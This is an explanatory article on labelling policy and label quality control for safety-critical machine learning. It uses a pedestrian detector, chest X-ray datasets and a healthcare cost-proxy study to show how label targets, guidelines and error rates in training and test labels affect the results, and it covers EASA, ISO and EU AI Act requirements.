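# Labelling Policy and Label Quality Control for Safety-Critical Machine Learning

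## What labels are, and what a labelling policy covers

A label is a recorded judgement about a data item that developers use to train or test a machine-learning model. It can be a class, a box or a score. A radiologist who marks a scan as showing a lung nodule produces a label, as does a contract worker who draws a box around a pedestrian in a photograph or a program that draws the box automatically. A labelling policy is the set of decisions about what to label, who does it, how good the labels have to be, how to check them and how to deal with errors. It matters most where a mistake in the finished system can injure someone, as in cars, aircraft and medical devices.

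### How a model learns from labels

Suppose a carmaker wants its cars to brake automatically for pedestrians. A camera takes pictures, a model called the detector marks the people in them, and the car brakes if someone is in its path. No engineer can write rules that reliably recognise a pedestrian from millions of pixel values, so the developers use supervised learning, in which a model learns a task from examples that include the answer. Labellers draw a box around every pedestrian in many images. A training program then runs the model on each image, compares its boxes with the labellers' boxes, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the difference slightly. After enough rounds, the model should produce boxes like the labellers' on images it wasn't trained on.

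The developers divide the labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters. They use the validation set for tuning, which includes comparing versions of the model, deciding when to stop training, and choosing how confident the detector must be before a detection counts. Each of those choices fits the model slightly to the validation images, so the developers use the third set, the test set, only to measure the result. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommends in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning that in safety-related applications the test set should have no data points in common with the other two. Video data can meet this recommendation and still put almost identical images in different sets, because two frames from the same second are different data points. A careful team therefore splits its data by drive, which keeps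 neighbouring frames together.

All three sets are labelled. In training, the labels specify what the detector should learn, because it has no definition of "pedestrian" other than the boxes, and in testing they are the standard its output is compared with. If the same people labelled the training and test sets from the same instructions, one mistake can both cause a fault in the detector and hide it from the test.

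Suppose the test images show 10,000 pedestrians, 100 of them in wheelchairs, and the instructions define a pedestrian as "a person on foot". Following this definition, the labellers leave wheelchair users without a box in both the training and test images. Wheelchair users therefore count as background during training, and the detector learns to ignore them. In the test, the detector finds 9,405 of the 9,900 boxed pedestrians, and the developers report a detection rate of 95%. Measured against all 10,000 pedestrians, the rate is 94.05%. The difference is small, but the detection rate for wheelchair users is zero. A better detector that found all 100 of them would look worse on this test, because each one would count as a false alarm.

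The missing labels for wheelchair users are a systematic label error, meaning a wrong label that recurs for the same kind of item. A random label error does not depend on the content of the item. If the labellers had instead missed 100 of the 10,000 pedestrians through random lapses of attention, about one of those 100 would have been in a wheelchair, and the other 99 wheelchair users would still have boxes. In both cases 1% of the pedestrians lack a label, so a developer cannot distinguish the two cases by the overall error rate.

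Labellers' lapses are probably never purely random. A tired labeller is more likely to overlook a small dark figure at the edge of the frame than someone in a yellow coat in the middle, so careless errors can be concentrated among the people a driver would also miss. EASA lists annotation errors among the threats to correct data, "especially" where a team annotates by hand, and asks for special attention to verifying labels because they are the "ground truth" for the model.

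### From the carmaker to the labeller

The carmaker in the example knows the hazard, which is a car that fails to brake for a person, but it buys the camera system from a supplier. The supplier trains the detector and orders labels from a contractor. The contractor's project manager writes instructions from the order and assigns images to labellers, who draw the boxes. There may be hundreds of labellers, and they may never have seen the streets in the pictures. A reviewer checks some of the finished boxes against the instructions, and the contractor sends the labels to the supplier.

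The question of whether a person in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian comes up at the bottom of this chain, when a labeller hesitates over an image, but the people who know why the answer matters are at the top. The reviewer passes the work because the labeller followed the instructions, which define a pedestrian as a person on foot.

Regulators and assessors place the responsibility on the company that seeks approval. In the concept paper, EASA expects this company, the applicant, to create, refine and review the annotation requirements. An applicant that outsources the work must also decide which data quality requirements the supplier has to meet. Team-NB and IG-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) has a similar rule for medical devices. It is a questionnaire from two associations of notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices before they go on sale in the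 EU. Its requirements also apply to any process the manufacturer outsources, and the manufacturer must document who is responsible for what when it applies to a notified body.

A labelling policy is how the carmaker gets its decisions down this chain, and how a labeller's doubts get back up. In working order, it covers:

1. The label target, which is the fact about the world that a label asserts. The carmaker might choose "a person the car could hit, whether walking, sitting or riding".
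2. Quality criteria, with the tightest limits on critical label errors, the kinds that the hazard analysis links to possible harm.
3. The labelling guideline, meaning the written instructions and example images.
4. The choice of labellers, their training and the test of their competence.
5. The number of people who label the same image independently, and a measure of how far they agree.
6. A rule for combining several labels into one, including who decides when labellers differ.
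7. The treatment of items that nobody can label reliably, such as a dim shape behind a bus shelter at night.
8. Checks on finished labels, and the result at which the carmaker rejects a batch.
9. A procedure for errors that come to light after acceptance.

Few teams complete that list in one pass. When a team tries the guideline on a few hundred images, it tends to find cases that the label target does not cover, and it has to go back to the first item.

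### Standards and questionnaires that advise

The fullest outline of labelling as a process is in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), whose Part 4, ISO/IEC 5259-4, gives labelling a clause of its own. ISO sells the text, but the table of contents is public. After sections on principles and methods, clause 8 has headings for eight steps:

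- labelling specifications
- participant roles
- tools or platforms
- establishing the task
- assigning the task
- controlling the process
- checking the quality of the results
- revising the results

Most parts of a labelling policy clearly fit under one of these headings. Ambiguous items and agreement between labellers have no separate heading, and it is unclear whether "revising", in the last step, includes correcting errors found months later. The clause is about four pages long, and the last three steps all begin on the same page, so developers can expect a framework more than a method. Like other ISO standards, this one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

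The notified bodies go into more detail about people. Eight of the questions in Team-NB and IG-NB's document deal with labelling, and each has a space for the law, standard or guideline behind it. The only reference given in those spaces is BS/AAMI 34971, a British and American guide to risk management for machine learning in medical devices.

| | What the notified bodies ask about | Reference they give |
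|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the manufacturer derives the labels from the intended use, and justifies the choice | None |
| 2 | Whether it has a labelling procedure for data that arrive without labels | None |
| 3 | Whether the procedure contains criteria for classification, with reasons | None |
| 4 | The required number, training and competence of labellers | None |
| 5 | How the manufacturer checks that competence | BS/AAMI 34971, clause 4.3 |
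| 6 | How it trains labellers and evaluates the training | BS/AAMI 34971, clause 4.3 |
| 7 | How it reviews the correctness of labels systematically, and why in that way | BS/AAMI 34971, clause 5.3.2 |
| 8 | How it monitors that labellers remain able and willing to perform | None |

The associations meant to back their questions with references, but gave none for five of the eight. Answering the first question would have exposed the carmaker's mistake, because a label that excludes some people in the road is hard to justify in a system intended to protect them. The eighth is unusual in treating a labeller's motivation as something to monitor, which makes sense because it is hard to stay alert through hundreds of scans a day. None of the eight directly addresses how often labellers agree with one another.

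Team-NB and IG-NB present the questions as best practice, not as mandatory. A manufacturer would still be unwise to rely on their voluntary status, because it must show under EU device law that its product meets general safety and performance requirements, and a notified body decides case by case whether an AI-based device can be certified. The associations adopted this version on 14 November 2024 and left the AI Act to a later, comprehensive revision, so an applicant should ask its notified body which edition it uses.

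For cars, the closest counterpart is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It extends two older vehicle standards, ISO 26262 on malfunctions and ISO 21448 on systems that work as designed but still fall short. A detector that fails to detect wheelchair users because they had no labels falls under ISO 21448, since no part of it has broken. Clause 11 covers data and describes a dataset life cycle that runs from safety analysis and requirements through design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance. The safety analysis is the longest part, at about six pages. No heading mentions labelling, and the headings alone do not show what ISO recommends about it.

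The specification does not give carmakers a fixed error limit. Its introduction describes detailed requirements as impossible, given the range of applications and the speed of change. The specification concentrates instead on principles for an assurance argument, which is a structured, project-specific case that the AI parts of a vehicle are safe enough. The carmaker's labelling policy and the results of its label checks would be evidence in that case. ISO leaves the hazard analysis to safety work at the level of the whole vehicle.

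### The AI Act, and when it applies

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, covers labelling for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Davenport (2025), who convenes the European working group on the matching data standard, sets out the wording in the presentation *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. Providers must manage their training, validation and testing data in a way that suits the system's purpose, through practices that include "annotation, labelling, cleaning". They must also address their assumptions about what the data measure and represent, which comes close to a duty to write down the label target. The data sets must be relevant to the system's purpose and representative enough of it, and providers must keep errors and gaps out of them "to the best extent possible".

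Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for acceptable error. A provider whose test set lacks 1% of its boxes will have to argue that this is acceptable, based on the system's purpose and what a better process could have achieved.

No one has to comply with the Act's high-risk duties yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, largely because the supporting standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement, according to the law firm Cooley. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028.

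The effect of the second date depends on the product, because the Act sorts those product laws into two lists in Annex I. Medical devices are in Section A, so Article 10 is due to apply to them directly. However, the European Parliament and Council told the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where a Section A law already gives equal protection, and in those cases the Commission may limit particular duties, including those in Article 10. Motor vehicles and aircraft are in Section B, and Article 10 is not among the few articles of the Act that apply to Section B products. The carmaker in the example therefore has no direct duty under Article 10, in 2028 or later, though the EU could write similar requirements into its vehicle rules.

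prEN 18284, a draft European standard on the quality and governance of datasets, should put Article 10 into practice. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it covers training, validation and test data and includes ways to measure correctness. The June 2025 draft that Davenport outlined had a full clause on annotations, with parts on bias and on deliberately poisoned labels. It dealt separately with the "semantic independence" of test data, which seems to refer to the problem of the neighbouring video frames. The standard was still under development in July 2026, as Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) shows, although a companion standard on quality management had been published.

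According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the European standards bodies can finish AI standards faster by skipping the final vote after a favourable result in the enquiry, the stage at which national members comment. They then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If the dataset standard takes this route, its first edition could be published with known objections to the annotation clause unanswered.

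Aviation shows how Article 10 might reach a Section B industry. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 10. The consultation ran for three months and was the first of two stages, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported. In a conference paper the following September, EASA (2026) still described the specifications as a proposal. EASA counted controls on labelling among the evidence that authorities need, and suggested that authorities ask applicants how they selected and labelled their datasets. Meanwhile, applicants can work from EASA's concept paper, which EASA describes as not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". A proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August,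 extends the concept paper to further AI techniques and to more advanced automation.

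## Deciding what each label asserts

The error in the wheelchair example came from the label target, not the labellers. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what a system should do and what its developers specified. Its case study is a driverless train, but the carmaker has the same gap, because its system should detect "a person the car could hit" and its label target was "a person on foot".

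*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about labelling for self-driving systems. One vague definition it describes left it unclear whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. A machine-learning expert at a supplier said that labellers sometimes don't understand why they are labelling certain things.

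### Writing the target down

A written target needs five parts: the property that the label asserts, the object that has the property, the moment at which it holds, the evidence that labellers may use, and the reference standard, which is the best available way of settling a dispute. For the pedestrian detector, the carmaker could fill them in like this. (Lidar is a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.)

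| Part | Entry for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Property | This is a person the car could hit, whether walking, sitting or riding. The box encloses the whole body, including hidden parts. |
| Object | Each person separately, including wheelchair users, cyclists, road workers and people lying on the road. Not people inside vehicles, reflections or posters. |
| Moment | The instant at which the camera took the image. |
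| Evidence | The image, the video from two seconds before it to two seconds after, and the lidar recording. Some part of the person must be visible in the image itself. |
| Reference standard | Two senior reviewers who study all the recordings of the scene. For positions, also a sample of staged scenes on a test track, where engineers have measured where everyone stood. |

The second line narrows the first, which is too broad. The car could hit a bus and so, in a sense, the passengers in it, but nobody wants a separate box for each of 40 passengers. Several other entries could reasonably have been different.

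### The visible part or the whole body

If a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, the labeller can draw the box around the visible part or extend it down to where the feet must be.

The choice can affect braking, because a system with one camera often estimates a person's distance from where their feet meet the road in the image. On flat ground the distance is *f* × *h* / *p*, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *h* is its height above the road, and *p* is the number of pixels between the horizon and the bottom of the box. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.4 metres up, the feet of someone 20 metres away are 70 pixels below the horizon. If the parked car hides the lowest 70 centimetres of the person, a box around the visible part ends 35 pixels below the horizon, and the formula gives 40 metres. At 50 km/h, the system would calculate 2.9 seconds to impact when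 the actual time was 1.4 seconds.

An ordinary test could miss this. Testers often accept a detection if the area it shares with the labelled box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A person 1.7 metres tall is 85 pixels high at 20 metres, and the visible part is 50 pixels high. If the label covers the whole body and the detector returns only the visible part at the same width, the overlap is 50/85, or 59%, so the detection passes even though it puts the person at double the true distance.

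The argument for boxing only the visible part of a person is that the labeller can see it. The rest is a guess, and two careful labellers may put the feet in different places. In this example, guessing does less harm than leaving the legs out, because an error of 10 pixels either way gives 17.5 or 23.3 metres, both much closer to 20 than 40 is. But when only a hand shows above a car bonnet, a full-body box is mostly guesswork, and the detector trains on pixels of bonnet as if they were a person. Visible boxes still involve some guesswork. A university researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that labellers may interpret an instruction to mark only visible parts in different ways.

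A carmaker that can afford it should probably order two boxes for each person, one around the full body and one around the visible part. Developers can compare them to estimate roughly how much of each person is hidden, then report the detection rate for half-hidden people separately. If the budget covers only one box, the full-body box is the better choice for this detector. The argument for it would be weaker if the car measured distance by radar.

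### Evidence the detector will not have

The finished product has only a camera, but labellers can also use lidar data from the car that recorded the training data, and they can look ahead in its video. A dark shape beside a bus shelter may turn out, a second later, to be a man waiting to cross. The labelling policy needs to state whether he should get a box in the earlier image.

One objection is that the label would then contain information the detector cannot obtain. This objection holds when no part of the person is visible. If a child hidden behind a van runs out a second later, a box marking the child in the earlier image would enclose only part of the van. Training on many such boxes would push the detector towards marking people wherever vans are parked, and in testing each box would count as a miss that no camera-based detector could have avoided. The record therefore requires some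 part of the person to be visible. The carmaker still has to deal with the hidden child, for example by limiting the car's speed past parked vans, and labellers can tag such scenes so that the safety engineers can find them.

The man at the bus shelter is faintly visible in the image. If labellers work from single images, they will tend to overlook the same people the detector does, and the test will count neither mistake. Suppose labelling from single images produces 10,000 boxes in the test set, and the detector finds 9,500 of those people, or 95%. Labellers then use video and lidar to find another 400 people, mostly in night scenes, and the detector finds 100 of them, or 25%. Its overall detection rate falls to 92.3% (9,600 out of 10,400).

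There is a strong case for using all the evidence in the test set. The case is less clear for training, since boxes on a few grey pixels may produce more false alarms than detections. A supplier can train with and without these boxes and compare the results on the same test set.

### Present facts and predictions

A supplier may want labels for "intends to cross" because an emergency brake would work better if it could detect who was about to step off the kerb. But an intention is a state of mind, so no recording can settle a disagreement between two labellers about what a stranger intends, and the last line of the record stays empty.

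"Enters the car's lane within two seconds" is a better target, because labellers can check it in the later frames. But the label still depends on what the recording car did. A woman who starts towards the kerb, sees the car and waits will get the label "did not cross", although she would have crossed if the driver had slowed down. Once cars brake in response to such predictions, they also change the outcomes recorded in later labels. Team-NB and IG-NB list this effect, called performative prediction, among the risks that makers of medical devices should assess. They suggest checking for a shift in the data and, if necessary, monitoring a control group that the predictions do not affect.

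The carmaker's record describes only the present. A separate component, with its own labels and tests, can estimate where people are heading. The drawback is that posture and gaze can reveal a good deal about what a pedestrian will do next, and training a detector only on boxes doesn't reward it for learning these cues.

### What counts as the truth about a chest X-ray

In medicine, the reference standard can change what a label means. The label "pneumonia" on a chest X-ray could mean that the radiologist mentioned it in the report, that one reader saw signs of it in the image, that a panel agreed on those signs, or that laboratory tests or the later course of the illness confirmed it.

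Reports are the cheapest source of labels, because hospitals already have them. The US National Institutes of Health used a program to extract labels for 14 diseases from the reports for ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) describes how such extraction fails. In another large dataset, MIMIC-CXR, a radiologist wrote "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", and a program labelled the image as pneumonia. Programs also usually assign labels to a whole report, which may cover several images, including some that do not show the finding.

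A board-certified radiologist later reviewed around 700 images from ChestX-ray14 and a set of upper-limb X-rays. For ChestX-ray14, the positive predictive value (the share of positive labels that are correct) was mostly 10% to 30% lower than the figures in the dataset's documentation. The upper-limb labels were more accurate. The radiologist also found hidden stratification, where one class contains groups of cases that differ in important ways. For example, a collapsed lung already treated with a chest drain can have the same label as one that nobody has noticed. A tool for catching missed cases needs to detect the unnoticed ones, but a model can score well on the treated ones by recognising drains.

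*Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (Steiner and Shetty, 2019) describes how Google had 4,374 images from the ChestX-ray14 dataset relabelled. Three radiologists reviewed each image and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team chose four findings, including fractures and collapsed lungs, for which the image alone is an important first source of evidence, which made them suitable targets for a model that would see only the image.

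Google's results also show the risk of relying on a single radiologist to label images. Four other radiologists read the test images independently. Of the collapsed lungs the panel had identified, they detected about 79% in ChestX-ray14 but only 52% in a second dataset, from hospitals in India. A panel does better because one member may notice what the others overlooked, but it can still only judge what the image shows.

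A biopsy can establish whether a lung nodule is cancer, which a panel cannot reliably do from an X-ray. But doctors mostly biopsy nodules that already look suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied patients has few harmless-looking nodules and few of the cancers that everyone missed. Follow-up can fill some of that gap, since a nodule that hasn't grown in two years is probably benign, but it is slow, patients drop out, and a disease found later may have begun after the scan. Some cancers that a biopsy confirms will also be invisible on the X-ray.

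Labels taken from reports can differ from labels taken from images even when experts assign both. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) used 650 X-rays and their reports from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without the reports, and the reports without the images. A senior radiologist resolved their disagreements about the images. Across 12 findings, the report labels were negative for 469 of the 794 positives in the image labels. Conversely, the image labels were negative for 245 of the 618 positives in the report labels.

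Much of this has to do with context. The senior radiologist explained that doctors ordinarily use the patient's history to decide what a shadow on the lung means, but the people labelling images did not have it. The choice of label also affected which model looked best. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, Fytas and colleagues ranked a group of fine-tuned models by each kind of label, and the two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.21.

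Which kind of label is suitable depends on what the tool does and what information it receives. Reports are a reasonable target for a tool that drafts reports and has access to the patient's history. They are less suitable for a tool that receives only the image, because they include conclusions that the image may not support.

Developers still use the mined labels. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), published in November, used ChestX-ray14 for training and X-rays labelled by panels of three or five radiologists for testing at other hospitals. This division is sensible when the budget is limited, because errors in the test labels distort the measurement. Better labels can also become unavailable. Fytas and colleagues note that the expert image labels for ChestX-ray14, apparently Google's, are no longer public.

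The *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) combines two of the sources. A language model extracted labels from reports, and three chest radiologists then checked each set of labels against the images without seeing the report. A label that passes asserts roughly that the report mentioned the finding and the image is compatible with it. But the radiologists saw the proposed labels, so they may have accepted some findings they would not have noticed on their own.

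### When spending stands in for illness

A proxy target is something easy to measure that stands in for the fact of interest. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known failure of a proxy target in a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

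The program used a patient's insurance claims from one year, excluding race, to predict the patient's medical costs in the next. Cost was the label, used as a proxy for the need for care. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those between the 55th and 97th were referred to their doctor for consideration. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital and compared them with the patients' medical records.

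At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse results on measures such as blood pressure and blood sugar than White patients with the same score. The program still predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

Both results hold because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors are among the likely reasons. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understates how ill Black patients are. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to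 46.5%.

To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained new models in the same way on the same patients and changed only the label. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The cost model was better at finding expensive patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the other model's group.

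The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, keeping the model's inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses, so the count may still understate their illness. The blood tests measure severity more directly, but only in patients who had them.

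### Why careful work cannot rescue a wrong target

Cost data come from billing records, and two clerks who add up the same bills will get the same total, so checking the sums more carefully would not have helped any patient get into the programme.

For yes-or-no labels, let *a* be the share of items where the label differs from the written target, and *b* the share where the written target differs from the fact that matters. The share of labels that are wrong about that fact is at least the difference between *a* and *b*, and at most their sum. Reviews and corrections reduce *a*, but even when *a* is zero, a share *b* of the labels is still wrong, however many people checked them. In the carmaker's test set, *b* is 1% for pedestrians overall and 100% for wheelchair users.

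Stricter checking can make the labels worse. Suppose some labellers ignored the wording and drew boxes around 30 of the 100 wheelchair users, because those were obviously people in the road. A strict reviewer would delete the 30 boxes as errors. The labellers would then agree perfectly, but the detector would have no labelled examples of wheelchair users.

Fytas and colleagues report a real case of high agreement on a questionable target. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, the two radiologists who labelled the reports reached a kappa of 0.94, the highest of the four findings compared. Agreement between those labels and the final image labels was about 0.22, the lowest of the four. A developer who saw only the 0.94 would have no reason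 to doubt the labels, even for a device that reads only images.

### Testing a target before labelling starts

The easiest way to test a label definition is to imagine a model that reproduces the labels perfectly and look for someone who would still get hurt. If the target is "a person on foot", a vehicle with a perfect detector can still hit a wheelchair user. A perfect model of healthcare cost fails to flag a sick patient on whom the health system spends little. It helps to list people from the hazard analysis, such as a child on a scooter, a road worker kneeling at a manhole, or a man who has fallen off his bicycle, and check whether the definition, read literally, covers each of them.

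Next, the carmaker can imagine a disagreement between two labellers and check whether the reference standard would settle it. "Intends to cross" fails this test, as does any target where the only way to settle a disagreement is to let the more senior person decide.

A trial on real data can catch problems the team didn't foresee. The team labels a few hundred items by the proposed target and again by the best standard it can afford, then compares the two sets of labels separately for each group of people. It should deliberately include images of rare groups, because a random sample may contain too few of them. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, a random sample of 300 pedestrians will contain about three wheelchair users, and there is a 5% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) that it contains none.

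Developers can test a proxy by comparing its values between groups with the same real need. The $1,801 gap in spending was in the hospital's records, so a developer could have looked for it before training anything. If labels for two possible targets already exist, developers can also train a quick model on each and compare whom the models select, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

Someone also has to be responsible for asking whether the target is appropriate. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether it is "an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs". A yes-or-no answer is easy to give without much thought, so a written justification is better. For design choices in general, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest requiring a set number of independent experts to review and approve the reasons, with the number depending on how critical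 the application is. For the pedestrian detector, at least one of these experts should come from the carmaker's safety team, which knows the hazards.

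## Setting quality criteria from the hazards

Once the carmaker has decided what a label means, it has to decide how many wrong labels it can accept. Requiring at least 99% of labels to be correct is not enough, because the test set in which every wheelchair user lacked a box would have met that requirement. A useful limit depends on which labels are wrong and how the carmaker uses them. Their use matters because errors in training labels can change the detector, whereas errors in test labels change the carmaker's estimate of how well it works.

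### Errors in training labels

Early research found that neural networks can learn well despite random label errors. Schnitzer and colleagues cite papers from 2018 to 2022 for this finding, including *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*.

This is mostly because correct labels outnumber wrong ones. Suppose labellers miss one pedestrian in five, purely at random. In any group of similar images, four out of five pedestrians still have boxes, so training pushes the detector towards marking such people more often than away from it. The detector's confidence drops to about 80%, but it still finds them unless the developers accept only detections with a confidence above, say, 90%. But if labellers miss four wheelchair users out of five, the detector's confidence for wheelchair users tends towards 20%, and it will miss them at most confidence thresholds. Collecting more images with the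 same fault only brings its confidence closer to 20%.

In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic label errors on 500 ultrasound images of the heart. They trained a standard network to outline the left ventricle, its muscular wall and the left atrium. Before training, they corrupted a share of the labels by leaving out part of a structure, enlarging or shrinking its outline, or giving it the label of its neighbour. Random errors could affect any structure, while systematic errors were always the same mistake, such as a shrunken outline or a muscular wall labelled as ventricle.

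Random errors had little effect on the final network, which surprised the researchers. Systematic errors did clearly more damage when the outlines were shrunken or the labels merged, though the network still performed fairly well with incomplete labels. It also performed well with moderate levels of systematic error, up to 50% of the images, presumably because the other images still showed the correct outline. The wheelchair users in the carmaker's training set are a harder case because they have no correct labels.

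Errors made by a labelling program probably behave more like systematic errors, because a program tends to repeat its mistakes on similar images. In *Good Enough?*, Jaus, Marinov and colleagues (2025) replaced the original organ outlines in four sets of CT scans with outlines drawn by seven models. They trained new networks on each version and compared the results with the original outlines. Better labels generally gave better networks, but the gains shrank as the labels approached the originals. Good labels also mattered more in the small datasets (100 and 200 scans) than in the largest (5,200 scans).

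The result was different for pre-training, in which a network learns from a large general dataset before it is fine-tuned on a smaller, cleaner one. Jaus and colleagues found no evidence that strict label quality mattered in this first stage. The worst outlines came from a model with an average Dice score of only 39.4 on the largest dataset. (The Dice score measures overlap, from 0 for none to 100 for identical outlines.) Networks pre-trained on that model's outlines still performed about as well as the others after fine-tuning.

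A carmaker can therefore save money on pre-training labels and spend it on the final training set. But these are average scores for organs that nearly everyone has, so they don't show whether the final training can make up for pre-training labels that left out a rare group. It could hardly do so if the clean dataset left the group out too.

### Relabelling a driving dataset

Chan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*, measured the effect of better labels on vehicle detection. They worked with KITTI MoSeg, a set of 1,449 street images taken from the widely used KITTI dataset, and relabelled all of it by hand three times:

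- The first version followed strict rules. Each box had to be at least 15 pixels wide and high and fit the visible part of the vehicle to within 3 pixels, and labellers had to add a box if more than 20% of one side was visible.
- For the second version, one of the researchers boxed every vehicle a person could identify, however small or hidden, with the same 3-pixel tolerance.
- For the third version, the researchers only deleted boxes. They removed those that contained no vehicle, those around fully hidden vehicles, and duplicates.

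The original labels had 7,459 boxes. The second version had 9,530, an increase of 28%. The third had 6,829, which is 630 fewer than the original, although the article's text gives the number of deleted boxes as 612.

The team then trained three types of detector (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv5 and DETR) on each of the four sets of labels and tested each trained detector against all four sets. They scored the detectors by mAP50, or mean average precision, counting a detection as correct if it met the 50% overlap rule described earlier. When developers lower the confidence required for a detection, the detector finds more vehicles but usually raises more false alarms. Average precision combines these effects into one number, the area under a curve that plots the share of detections that are correct against the share of vehicles found. A perfect detector scores 1. The "mean" is an average over classes,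 but vehicles were the only class here.

Chan and colleagues report gains of up to 9% from better labels, produced by full relabelling. Against the second version's test labels, training on the second version instead of the original raised the score from 0.809 to 0.853 for Faster R-CNN, from 0.753 to 0.844 for YOLOv5 and from 0.646 to 0.755 for DETR. The 9% matches the gain for YOLOv5, but DETR gained more, at 11 percentage points. The YOLOv5 baseline is a little doubtful because three of the four scores in its row are identical to those for YOLOv5 trained on the first version, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error.

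Part of the gain could come from labelling style, since a detector trained on one person's boxes has an advantage when tested on that person's boxes. Style can't explain the whole gain, because YOLOv5 and DETR also improved on the original test labels, although Faster R-CNN got slightly worse on them.

Deleting false boxes from the training set helped much less. On the same test labels, YOLOv5 gained 2.3 points, Faster R-CNN lost 1.3 and DETR lost 3.9. The researchers suggest that DETR may have scored lower because it had fewer examples. These results come from one small dataset with no pedestrians, but they give the carmaker some reason to worry more about missing boxes than false ones when it sets limits for training labels.

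### Errors in test labels

The same experiment shows that changing the test labels can change a detector's score even when the detector stays the same. Faster R-CNN trained on the original labels scored 0.802 on the original test set. When the researchers deleted the false boxes from the test set, the same detector scored 0.882.

The arithmetic is simplest for a task with two classes, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" for a given part of an image. Let *p* be the share of items that the model gets wrong, *e* the share that the labels get wrong, and *c* the share that both get wrong. With only two classes, a model and a label that are both wrong agree with each other, so the test counts an error only when exactly one of them is wrong. The model alone is wrong on *p* − *c* of the items and the label alone on *e* − *c*, so the measured error rate is

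*p* + *e* − 2*c*.

If the errors are independent, *c* is *p* times *e*, which is tiny when both are small. A model with a true error rate of *p* = 0.1%, tested against labels with an error rate of *e* = 1%, will show an error rate of about 1.1%. Nearly all of the apparent model errors in this test are label errors, so improving the model further would barely change the measured rate.

That mistake is expensive but fairly safe. Errors that coincide are dangerous. If *p* and *e* are both 1% and *c* is 0.8%, the test shows 0.4%, and the model looks more than twice as good as it is. Such errors are likely because labellers tend to overlook the same dim figures as the detector, which may also have learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes.

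A developer can estimate *e* by having experts recheck some of the labels, but *c* is harder to find out. Without *c*, the developer can conclude from a measured error rate *d* only that the true rate lies between the difference of *d* and *e* and their sum. In the last example, *d* = 0.4% and *e* = 1%, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.4%. The developer can therefore be sure that a model's error rate is below some limit, whatever the overlap in errors, only if *d* + *e* is below that limit. If 1% of the test labels are wrong, the developer cannot use this rule to show that the model's error rate is below 1%, even if *d* is zero.

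When a detector misses a person whom the labellers also missed, the test does not record the failure. Suppose labellers overlook 200 of 10,000 pedestrians. The detector misses 150 of those 200, because they are harder to detect, and 98 of the other 9,800. The test checks the detector only against the 9,800 labelled pedestrians, so the measured miss rate is 98 out of 9,800, or 1.0%. The true miss rate is 248 out of 10,000, or 2.5%. The test also counts the detector's 50 correct detections of unlabelled pedestrians as false alarms.

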